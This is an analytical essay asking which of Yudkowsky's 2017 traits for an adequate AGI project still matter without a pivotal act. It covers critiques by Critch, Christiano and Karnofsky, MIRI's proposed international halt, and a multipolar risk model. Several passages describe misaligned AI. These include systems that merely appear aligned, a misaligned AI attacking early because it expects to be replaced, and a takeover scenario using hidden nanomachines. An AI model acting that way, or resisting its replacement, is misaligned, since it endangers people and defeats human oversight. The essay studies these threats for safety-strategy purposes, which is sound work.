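# Which traits demanded of an adequate AGI project still matter without a plan to halt its rivals

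## The demanded traits and the pivotal-act plan behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ on how capable the system must be. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on what might follow if the US government took direct control of AGI development, uses a common definition, AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, focuses on science. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he writes of "STEM-level" AGI, and one of his test cases is a system that matches smart humans at all the scientific work people do in a hard science. An AGI project is any organisation trying to build AGI, whether a company or a state programme.

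Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend. Developers of modern AI train a system until it behaves well, instead of writing out its goals line by line, and hope that the good behaviour reflects the right goals. Bensinger sees two separate ways this can fail. The system may only act as though it were pursuing the intended goal, while something else drives it. Or it may really pursue the intended goal, which turns out to be lethal when a very powerful system pursues it to the extreme.

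Bensinger expects a catastrophe rather than just a faulty product, partly because he thinks AI will become very powerful. In Go, AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating anyone alive within about a year. He expects something similar in science, since evolution never selected human brains for science, and software, unlike a brain, improves when its owners add computing power. He then argues that almost any plan for reaching a very ambitious goal works better if it includes gathering resources and removing possible threats. People depend on resources the system could use, and they might build a rival AI, so such a plan endangers them even if the system bears them no ill will.

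One reader objected that a hunter-gatherer asked to imagine airliners would also have predicted mass enslavement, seeing no other way to bring together so much research and so many resources. The reply was that this comparison involves only humans, who have human values, so it tells us little about machines that lack them. Developers describe the danger more mildly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects significant benefits from AGI and counts among its risks incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The list of traits below comes from the pessimistic end of this range. Its author assumed that an AGI kills everyone unless somebody does something difficult to prevent it.

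### The memo of 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used to complain that there was "no good guy group in AGI", meaning that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project that was even close to worth joining. An AI researcher asked him what qualities such a "good project" would have, and he answered in November 2017 with an informal memo. MIRI published it on 30 May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Bensinger, who posted it, explained in the comments that MIRI staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a rewrite they were happy with. They published it nearly unedited, with reminders of its date throughout the text.

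Yudkowsky was comparing DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab as they were in 2017, and some of his remarks concern board members who have since left. He judged then that no project came close to being adequate. DeepMind was the obvious candidate on resources and OpenAI did better safety research, but he thought neither had got out of "the basement" in its understanding of alignment.

The memo has six traits (Yudkowsky's word is "dimensions"):

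- Trustworthy command: the people who control the project, legally and in practice, understand the danger and will act on it.
- Research closure: the project can keep its results inside a trusted group, where the usual default is to publish.
- Strong opsec (operational security): outsiders such as foreign intelligence agencies cannot steal the code, or enough information to rebuild it within about a year.
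- Common good commitment: leaders and staff have a credible commitment to the welfare of people alive now and to a good long-run future.
- Alignment mindset: everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard, and someone with authority can invent deep new safety measures.
- Requisite resources: the project has the computing power, talent and unshared insights to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

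The researcher had asked what "minimal, adequate, and good" performance would look like on each trait. Yudkowsky replied that he tends to see only "adequate" and "not adequate", but he tried to answer in the spirit of the question by describing "token", "improving" and "adequate" levels for each. For opsec, the token level means that random people cannot wander through the building. At the improving level, the project encrypts its material and an amateur cannot steal it. At the adequate level, a major government cannot steal it unnoticed without a nonroutine effort, and the code runs on machines with no outside connection, in a room with guards who have security clearances.

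Only command, opsec and resources have a level above that, "excellent", and it is an odd sort of top mark, because Yudkowsky doubted in all three cases that a project should reach for it. Military-grade security, for example, would mean involving bodies that can deploy military force, and he did not see how a project could do that and keep a trustworthy command. Resources has a further level called "unrealistic": a single global project with orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else, no rivals, and ten or more extra years to get alignment right. He advised against trying to create it. So the mark that counts is "adequate", and "token" and "improving" are grades of failure. (The memo is not perfectly consistent here. Its opening summary asks for a lead of one year or more, which the scale later grades as merely "improving". The adequate level is two years.)

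A project is operationally adequate, in the phrase that MIRI took up, when it meets the required level on every trait, so a high mark on one does not make up for a low mark on another. Yudkowsky would give OpenAI even a token score on resources only if it were adequate on the other five traits. A merged project scores at the level of its weaker partner. If a project with adequate closure joins one with improving closure, the result is a closed silo inside an open organisation, and the whole scores "improving".

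### Internal pressure

The list has no separate item for resilience to internal pressure, meaning a project's ability to keep its safety commitments when its own board, managers or staff push the other way, but the idea appears under three other items. Under command, Yudkowsky imagines a board that suddenly decides to open-source the AI. He wants the technical leadership to be able to erase the disks, and the board to accept this in advance. Under closure, he describes a workplace where researchers may keep a dangerous result unpublished, but only "at moderate personal cost", because colleagues find it arrogant to think one's own ideas that important. Under alignment mindset, he asks for a technical lead with "effectively unlimited political capital" inside the organisation, meaning someone nobody there can overrule on safety.

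MIRI restated the list at least twice, and neither version lists the item separately. In a December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) named the same six traits (with "security mindset" in place of "alignment mindset") and added a seventh, "heavy prioritization of alignment work". The seventh comes closest, but a project can give alignment a high priority this year and drop it next year under pressure from investors. Some time after November 2018, MIRI repeated the seven in a reply under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* and explained the less clear ones. Its explanation of trustworthy command includes the condition that non-technical leaders cannot interfere, and will not object, if the technical leaders need to delete a code base or abort the project. MIRI thus treats resilience to pressure from above as part of trustworthy command, and does not mention pressure from colleagues.

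The omission makes some sense on the memo's own terms. In an adequate project, all the staff agree with closure, every board member understands the danger, and everybody expects alignment to be terribly hard, so there would be little internal pressure to resist. A project without that unanimity could face more pressure, and Yudkowsky thought every project of his day fell short of it.

### The pivotal act

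Yudkowsky writes in the memo that the adequate project should aim for the least dangerous AGI that can "prevent the next AGI project from destroying the world". This describes a pivotal act, though he does not use that term in the memo.

He had written up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a reference site. The present definition there covers actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", a timescale chosen to keep the bar high. The word "pivotal" at first covered world-ending events as well, but by late 2021 researchers kept it for beneficial ones. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the term is guarded on Arbital because people will want to stretch it and should not. An AI that proves theorems would not qualify, because although it would help mathematics, which might help alignment research, it would be one contribution among thousands. An AI that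 ran human researchers as software would qualify if it gave them decades or centuries of unhurried work before anyone else could build AGI. In arguments about AGI projects, the term nearly always refers to a single large action, taken with the help of AGI, that stops any other project from destroying the world.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "melt all GPUs". GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run AI. In the example, an AGI designs self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air, destroy those chips everywhere, and do nothing else. He chose it because every pivotal act he can think of lies far outside what politicians or the public would accept, and with this one he can truthfully tell a shocked listener that nobody plans to carry it out. It is also a poor choice technically, because machines that operate all over the Earth without hurting anyone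 would be very hard to align, harder than the act he says he has in mind and does not name. He uses the example to show how much power a pivotal act would take, and calls it a mild overestimate.

The plan calls for a pivotal act because the first groups to build AGI would not be the only ones for long. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that, if many other things went well, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI. The first of them might well be careful, but the technology would keep spreading and would sooner or later reach somebody who made the system powerful enough to be lethal. Building a weak, harmless AGI does not prevent this, because the next group can still build a dangerous one. He believes that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everybody else, so the leading project has to align a powerful system within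 its lead time (the time that the nearest rival needs to catch up).

The essay on the guarded term "pivotal act" complains that many people use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years. A reply there allows that a delay could count if someone has a further plan to turn those years into a lasting good outcome. Another participant wanted to drop the concept. He compared the problem to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with layers of protection throughout the plant and only rarely with one heroic intervention, and he rejected the assumption that many small changes generally do not add up. The defence was that general rules about complex systems ignore nearly everything we know about this one, and that humanity dies by default unless somebody uses new technology to stop AGI from spreading. The two sides disagree mainly about whether enough ordinary improvements could achieve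 the same result, and less about what a pivotal act is. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch accepts that the world needs a change that large but thinks it is harmful to seek it from a single institution.

### From a good future back to an adequate project

In the same fundraising appeal, MIRI placed the adequate project in a chain of eight steps. It worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking for the most likely way each step could come about, until it reached something people could work on today.

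Step 1 is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that very little could be said with confidence about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it would make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs step 2, a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and solve problems such as full alignment for autonomous systems. That period cannot begin while AGI might wipe everyone out within a few decades, because people would be making irreversible decisions in a hurry. So step 3 is to end the acute risk.

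Step 4 is a technology that can achieve that end. MIRI said there were several plausible candidates but did not name them. It expected AGI to arrive before any of them, so in step 5 a limited, "task-directed" AGI carries out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to produce the technology. Steps 3 to 5 together describe the pivotal act without using the term.

Step 6 requires somebody to build this system, which MIRI called a "minimal aligned AGI". *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the system's capabilities should be minimal, because each further ability is another thing to align and another point of failure. It calls for safety work to be as thorough as possible, so that the system fails safely even if it turns out much smarter than its designers intended. At least two readers had taken the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if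 developers should do as little safety work as they could get away with.

MIRI expected any success at step 6 to depend on two things. The first (step 7a) is that an operationally adequate project has a technological lead large enough to let it spend substantial time on safety. The second (step 7b) is that the developers understand their system from the inside and can say which part solves which problem, much as a security engineer can explain simply why a program has no hidden holes. That understanding depends on step 8, which is to steer research early towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. MIRI aimed its own research at step 8. The follow-up post also corrected the misreading that MIRI intended to build an AGI itself.

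The chain is also conditional. It describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things had gone well, and gives no probability that they will. A footnote adds that MIRI considers other paths to a good outcome less likely, but likely enough to deserve some of the world's effort.

The six traits describe the organisation that was supposed to get the world from step 7 to step 3. Even within the chain, the organisation's lead both gives it time to make its own system safe and lets it act before anyone else has a dangerous one. A project that never meant to stop its rivals would still want the time to make its system safe.

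In a multipolar world, several projects reach dangerous capability and none of them can or will shut the others down. No project in such a world can pass Yudkowsky's test as he wrote it, however careful it is, because the criteria include a plan to stop rivals. To score "adequate" on alignment mindset, an organisation must be "targeting the minimal AGI" that will stop the next project. A lab that understood alignment perfectly but meant to leave its competitors alone would fail that criterion.

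## Plans that leave rival projects running

As far as AI safety researcher Andrew Critch could tell in April 2022, no company close to AGI had adopted the pivotal-act plan. He named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and said he was relieved. He still argued against the plan at length in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) because he had heard dozens of people argue for it. Some were joking, but when he pressed the dozen or more who were serious, they said an AGI lab should shut down the others by force because nobody else would.

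### Critch's case against the intention

The argument he kept hearing has three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually and cause extinction. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware, perhaps with nanotechnology that attacks GPUs or drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse (EMP) charges, which disable electronics.

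Critch agrees with both premises, except that he replaces "the group allows" with "the world allows", which brings in everyone else who might stop a dangerous project. But he denies that the conclusion follows, because a group with a safe AGI doesn't have to shut such projects down itself. Well before it has AGI, a leading company will probably have developed abilities that outsiders thought impossible or harmless. It can demonstrate these to influential people outside the race, who can then help bring in regulation. He would still have companies advise governments and help them with the work, but he objects to one company doing all of it and making every judgement call.

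Critch uses "force" here to cover more than violence, including hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, generating media campaigns to get the competitors closed down by law, and threatening them until they stop.

Critch predicts that a plan to attack rival projects would do most of its harm long before any attack. The project has to hire people who can live with that plan. He expects such people to find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will then keep their distance. Trust inside the project will weaken as the team grows and colleagues know each other less well. A new hire who questions the prevailing view may look like someone who could betray the plan. If the team does acquire a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves, and may do something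 rash.

A lab that plans to shut down all its rivals creates a winner-takes-all contest, in which each company races to keep some control over the future and to try out its own theory of safety. Staff who change jobs will spread word of the plan, and rivals may then fear for their lives, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. Critch expects frightened people to take more risks.

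These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of an organisation that went this way. They seem plausible to me as a description of how secretive, embattled groups behave, but nobody has tested them on an AGI project.

The adequate project Yudkowsky describes depends on staff and board members who agree about the danger. If Critch's prediction about internal distrust is right, a plan to attack rival projects would erode that agreement.

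Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan and build them. He adds that an AGI that carries out such an attack might be deceptive or misaligned in ways nobody understands.

One reader replied that the people Critch was criticising had made no logical error. They imagine a world like the present one, where most organisations don't worry about extinction, and they have little hope of persuading the United Nations or anyone else to act. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote, while agreeing that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm. The crux seems to be a third premise, that regulation has almost no chance. Critch shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises alone, but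 someone who adds the third can still reach it. Another reader suggested a trade-off, in which a plan with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. Critch preferred this to a choice between the two.

### Pivotal processes

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed an alternative to the plan. He still wants a change large enough to move humanity onto a safer path, which he calls a pivotal outcome. But he wants many institutions to each do part of the work, which he calls a pivotal process.

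Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear EMP emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions. Critch admits that the example needs far more detail, and asks readers to assume that it would be enough.

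Critch accepts Yudkowsky's point that no weak, safe act would be enough, but takes it as a reason why no single actor should attempt the job. A distributed process can go step by step, and it doesn't alarm everyone with the prospect of one group remaking the world. It also spares a lab from hiring people willing to break into other companies. A chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company for some greater good. Critch argues that a distributed process is safer and more practical than the alternative, but doesn't predict that it will succeed.

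Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how much more secure the internet would be, who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to submit their computers. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening these things are. Critch's proposal, he argued, sounded less frightening because it was vague, and nobody could tell whether it was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

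Another reader argued that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be large, complex and frequently updated, so a clever enough AI could hack it. A different reader thought that non-nuclear EMP devices still rely on explosive warheads, in which case a false alarm would launch something like a missile, possibly into China or Russia.

Yudkowsky's questions seriously weaken the example, but they do less to weaken the distinction behind it. It can matter who carries out a coercive measure, and with whose consent, even when the measure is the same. Still, Critch's claim that a distributed process would cause less alarm depends on what the process involves. If it requires surveillance of every country and force against those that refuse, many people will be alarmed no matter how many institutions share the work.

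### Making the world safer without one decisive act

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further than Critch and doubts that anything needs to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he lists three ways aligned AI systems can reduce the danger from unaligned ones, none of which has to save the world by itself. They can advance alignment research, help to demonstrate the risk convincingly, and consume the "free energy" (resources and opportunities that nobody has yet taken) that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If aligned systems already do the profitable work and have fixed the security holes, a rogue system has less to seize.

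This picture depends on the order of events. Christiano expects AI to be useful for research well before it is catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research in general, he thinks, it can also greatly speed up work on alignment. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check an AI's contributions to that work. Christiano replies that in nearly every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. (He also believes, against Yudkowsky, that developers can learn a great deal about alignment by trial and error.)

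Christiano also objects that many of Yudkowsky's examples require a lab to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power, and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary politics would require being extremely sure that politics will fail, and Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that sure.

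Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a decision not to build powerful AI would need international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much weaker. COVID-19 also lowered his confidence that humanity rises to new challenges. He still gives a political solution better odds than Yudkowsky gives to survival by any route. Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so they show where the two men differ but do little to settle who is right.

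Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act". She finds it loaded with assumptions and likely to drag people into unproductive political arguments. She prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. Somebody would still have to align an AI capable enough to be used in such a system. That is more demanding than Christiano's list of gradual contributions, partly because Kosoy thinks AI could improve much more suddenly than Christiano believes. Her term leaves open both the form of the defence and what happens to rivals, since a defence system might protect computers against attack or destroy other people's chips.

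### A careful company and an international agency

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) asks what a careful company should do when it is close to building dangerous AI and others are close behind. He calls this the deployment problem, and has compared it to a race through a minefield where one mine can endanger every racer. The company may cause a catastrophe itself if it hurries, but waiting may allow a less careful developer to cause one.

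In his scenario, an imaginary company, Magma, could build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. An imaginary agency, IAIA, tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty.

Until Magma has a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned, it works mainly on alignment and on protecting its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. It also looks for deals with other companies that would ease the race, and shares evidence about whether misalignment is a real danger and which safety methods work. Once it has such a system, it keeps improving the system to stay ahead of less safe ones. It works with governments and others to deploy such systems to strengthen the world's defences, and offers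 other developers cheaper and easier ways to align their own. Whether such defences can hold against a rogue AGI is a separate dispute.

This plan lets rivals keep running only as long as the defences look adequate. If even the best safe systems could not contain the harm from unsafe ones, Karnofsky wants IAIA, with help from Magma and other companies, to take drastic measures or recommend that governments do so. These could include clamping down on AI development, backed by credible threats to use powerful technologies. As a last resort, he can imagine Magma and IAIA taking a real risk with a possibly misaligned system because others are about to deploy something worse. He would set a high bar for this, since people are naturally inclined to think the world is better off if they act first.

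Karnofsky keeps a halt as a fallback and makes an agency mainly responsible for it. The plan depends on Magma and IAIA both being good actors and seeing each other that way, which he admits is a rosy assumption. He also thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety measures added only about 10% to the effort of building a powerful system, because so many groups might skip them.

### MIRI turns to governments

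MIRI, the source of the original list, has also changed its plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, reports that the organisation began to shift towards policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced this in early 2024. The announcement, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, gave both priority over research and made an agreement among the world's major governments one of MIRI's goals. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, and the release of ChatGPT had made people outside the field more willing to discuss the danger.

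MIRI's research scientists believe that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade will lead to "an unprecedented catastrophe" (MIRI, *The Problem*, 2024). Yudkowsky has told Kosoy that humanity should "back off and augment", meaning stop and enhance human intelligence before trying again. He doesn't expect a clever theory to solve alignment during the pause, and he doesn't think experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough.

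Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. They want governments to use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has good reason to believe it can resume without risking catastrophe. This could take decades. They compare the proposal with three other scenarios and rate the risks of each:

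| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. This resembles the pivotal-act plan, with a state in place of a lab, and MIRI's researchers now consider it unacceptably dangerous. Light-Touch is close to the present situation, in which private companies compete under limited regulation. The researchers call it untenable, partly because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to armies and economies. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold AI back by threatening to disrupt each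 other's projects.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to bring about such a halt. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the United States and China would lead it through a council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips in one cluster (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them to monitored facilities. Countries could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, in an emergency or after other measures fail, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

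The draft answers several of Yudkowsky's questions to Critch by setting out who watches which computers and what can happen to a country that refuses. It also comes close to what Critch meant by a pivotal process, since many governments and an international body would each do part of the work. The draft gives some support to both men, because several institutions can share the job, at least on paper, but the job still includes surveillance and, in the extreme case, bombing.

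MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) repeated that a halt was the only one of the four scenarios without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That autumn, Yudkowsky and other leaders endorsed a statement on MIRI's behalf, which noted that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has called for a halt to training general-purpose AI and for research to turn to narrower uses such as cancer treatment and safer self-driving cars, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Governments have not agreed to any such halt. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, Robert Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development, and proposes an international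 standards body as a more realistic step.

MIRI's new plan differs both from the pivotal act and from plans that leave rivals running, because governments would stop all the labs, including the leading one, however careful it was. In MIRI's 2017 chain, an adequate project first built a limited AGI, which then helped to end the acute risk. Under the treaty, governments would end the acute risk first, without needing an AGI. An adequate project would matter again only when development resumed. Until governments agree to a halt, though, the labs will keep competing, and it still matters which of Yudkowsky's traits they have.

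### A test for each trait

A simple test can sort out what each trait is worth in that situation. It comes from none of the writers above, and it has four steps:

1. List the reasons for demanding the trait.
2. Strike out every reason that holds only if the project itself plans to halt its rivals.
3. See what remains, and whether it supports the trait at the level Yudkowsky demanded or at a different one.
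4. Ask whether competition adds a new reason for the trait, or one against it.

The second step removes only reasons that depend on the project itself halting its rivals. A lab that shows governments evidence of danger, as Critch recommends, may help bring about a halt without planning to impose one, so a trait that helps it do this still matters.

Without a pivotal act, a project no longer needs a lead over its rivals in order to act first, but it still needs time to work on safety. It is an open question whether that requires two years, or a lead at all, because a lab could also gain time through an agreement with its competitors. Karnofsky wants the careful company to stay ahead so that its safe systems can help protect everyone else, but trying to stay ahead may also speed up the race he wants it to avoid.

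## What one careful lab achieves when its rivals are careless

A lab could have all six traits, and everyone could still die because of another company's mistake. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading organisation becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if all the powerful organisations held back, he argues, that would only postpone the problem unless progress in chips and algorithms stopped completely worldwide.

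On this view, a lab's virtues are worthless unless it also stops its rivals, so there is little point in asking which traits matter in a multipolar world. Whether the view is right depends on how dangerous the rivals are and whether a careful lab can make them less dangerous.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose that several labs build AGI, and that lab number i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. Humanity survives only if every lab avoids this. If the labs fail independently of each other, the chance of survival is the product of their separate chances of avoiding catastrophe, and the rest is risk:

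Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The table shows this calculation for five labs. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. In the last row, the safe lab finishes first one time in five and then halts the other four without mishap. The rest of the time, another lab finishes first and it is too late to halt anyone.

| | Careless labs at 10% each | Careless labs at 50% each |
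|---|---|---|
| All five labs careless | 41% | 97% |
| One lab perfectly safe, rivals continue | 34% | 94% |
| Safe lab halts its rivals if it comes first | 28% | 75% |

Making one lab perfectly safe lowers the total risk by about seven percentage points in the milder world and three in the harsher one. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest where rivals are very dangerous. One safe lab still doubles humanity's chance of survival there, but only from about 3% to about 6%. The benefit also shrinks as the technology spreads to more labs. If twenty labs each carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 88%, and making one of them perfectly safe lowers it to 86%.

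Halting the rivals is better than leaving them alone in both worlds, as long as the pivotal act goes well. But the act might itself cause the catastrophe, so a lab that comes first has to compare that danger with the risk from its four rivals if it doesn't halt them, which is 34% in the milder world and 94% in the harsher one. An act with a 50% chance of disaster would be reckless in the milder world but would reduce the risk in the harsher one.

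By Critch's argument about intentions, a plan to halt rivals has a further drawback, because rivals who fear a shutdown may hurry and take more risks. In the milder world, the gain from halting them disappears if the plan raises each rival's risk from 10% to about 13%. In the harsher world, no increase can cancel the gain. Even if the plan made every rival certain to cause a catastrophe unless halted, the safe lab would still come first and halt them one time in five, so the total risk of catastrophe would be 80%, compared with 94% if it left them alone. No increase can cancel the gain when each rival's initial risk is above about 33%.

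Critch and Yudkowsky thus diverge largely because they assume different levels of rival risk. Someone who thinks the other labs will probably avoid disaster has good reason not to frighten them, while someone who is nearly sure those labs will kill everyone has little to lose by doing so. Their disagreement about whether governments would step in is partly a disagreement about this risk too. The example makes the pivotal act look slightly better than it should, since a lab that does all the necessary safety work may come first less often than one time in five. If it comes first one time in ten, the totals are 31% and 84%.

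All these figures assume that the labs fail independently, which is unlikely. Labs train their systems in similar ways and might share a mistaken belief about what makes a system safe. In the extreme case, either all five fail or none does. Total risk in the milder world is then 10%, and a lab that takes precautions without sharing them does not reduce it, because the other four still fail together. But if the lab is safe because it has found the shared mistake, it can tell the others and remove the whole risk. Yudkowsky's view is closer to this extreme than to independent failure, since he thinks current methods would fail at any lab.

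The formula also leaves out time. A careful lab that can't prevent a catastrophe may still delay it, and the extra years could be enough for a discovery or a treaty. Most importantly, the formula leaves out any effect the careful lab has on its rivals' risk. If the lab could halve the risk at each of its four rivals, the total would fall to 19% in the milder world and 68% in the harsher one. Both figures are lower than those for a flawless pivotal act that succeeds one time in five.

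### Weakest links

Economists call a public good "weakest-link" when the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. The standard example is a low-lying island where each landowner maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The lowest stretch lets in the sea and the whole island floods, so a landowner who builds higher than the neighbours wastes money. The opposite is a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory develops a vaccine that the whole world can use. A pivotal act would turn AI safety from something close to a weakest-link good into a best-shot good.

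A lab's own safety matters more in the risk formula than a landowner's own wall does in the sea wall comparison, because it always reduces the total risk unless another lab is certain to fail. Still, the comparison suggests that a lab whose own risk is already low may do more good by reducing the risk elsewhere, just as a landowner whose wall is already high does more good by helping with the neighbour's.

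How high each landowner builds also depends on how high they expect the others to build. If they all expect high walls, nobody wants to leave the one low stretch, but if they all expect a low stretch somewhere, nobody bothers to build high. AI labs have a stronger temptation to skimp than the landowners do, because a lab that saves money and time on safety may also win customers from the labs that don't.

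### How a careful lab can change its rivals

Anthropic tried to improve its rivals' behaviour as well as its own. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) assessed the policy and reported both successes and failures.

Some of the influence came through safety methods that other companies can copy. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, mainly concerns help with chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. It switched these safeguards on in May 2025 and considers the burden reasonable. According to Anthropic, some other companies have introduced similar filters against bioweapons.

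The labs that most need a safety method are the least likely to put in the extra effort it takes, even if that is just the 10% that worried Karnofsky. A careful lab can therefore help its rivals most by making its methods easy to adopt, even when a more laborious method would protect its own systems slightly better.

Anthropic also hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would set a norm that rivals would follow, which it calls a "race to the top". Within a few months of the first RSP, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. California and New York have since passed laws that make frontier developers publish such frameworks, and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act contain similar provisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for this regulation.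 The sequence of events fits Anthropic's account, but the other two companies might have written frameworks anyway, and a published framework lowers the risk at a lab only if it changes what the lab does.

Anthropic had less success producing evidence that could move governments, on which Critch places much of his hope. It had expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a large trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

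Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases, but admits its uncertainty was a weak argument for others to do the same. It also found that governments had moved slowly and that the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. This is one company's experience over two and a half years. It gives little reason to think that ambiguous test scores will lead to regulation, and we can't infer from it how governments would respond to a clear demonstration of danger.

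A careful lab could also use its AI to defend everybody else. In the formula, good defences replace each pᵢ with d × pᵢ, where d is the share of failures they don't contain. If they contained half of all failures, a pᵢ of 10% would fall to 5%. The main disagreement is over how small d could be. A rogue AI needs only one way in, while the defenders have to guard every computer, laboratory and power station it might attack. But the defenders may have more computing power, and they can work in the open.

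*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives reasons to expect the early attackers to be weak. A misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may accept a poor chance of success, since waiting would mean certain defeat. A weak AI may also attack because it overestimates its strength, or because it wants something much smaller than control of the world. Failed attacks would warn people and show them which defences to repair.

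Yudkowsky's list *AGI Ruin* gives two reasons to doubt this hope. Problems that developers suppress in a weaker system may come back in a stronger one, and some problems may first appear only when the system is already fully dangerous. If so, beating the early rogue systems may be little evidence that the same defence will work against later ones. In his example of a lethal attack, an AI hides tiny machines in people's bodies and kills everyone at the same moment, so nobody can learn from it.

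The case is stronger for computer security, because engineers already know how to build machines that are very hard to attack. One commenter on *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argued that published attacks on hardware sound worse than they are. Rowhammer, for instance, flips bits in a computer's memory, but it works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and software, gets a program to run on the target, and can keep it running for minutes or even days. A system that never runs outside code and compares the results of three separate computers can resist such attacks without help from superhuman AI. But most people want computers that run whatever they download, so hardening the whole internet this way would make it much less useful.

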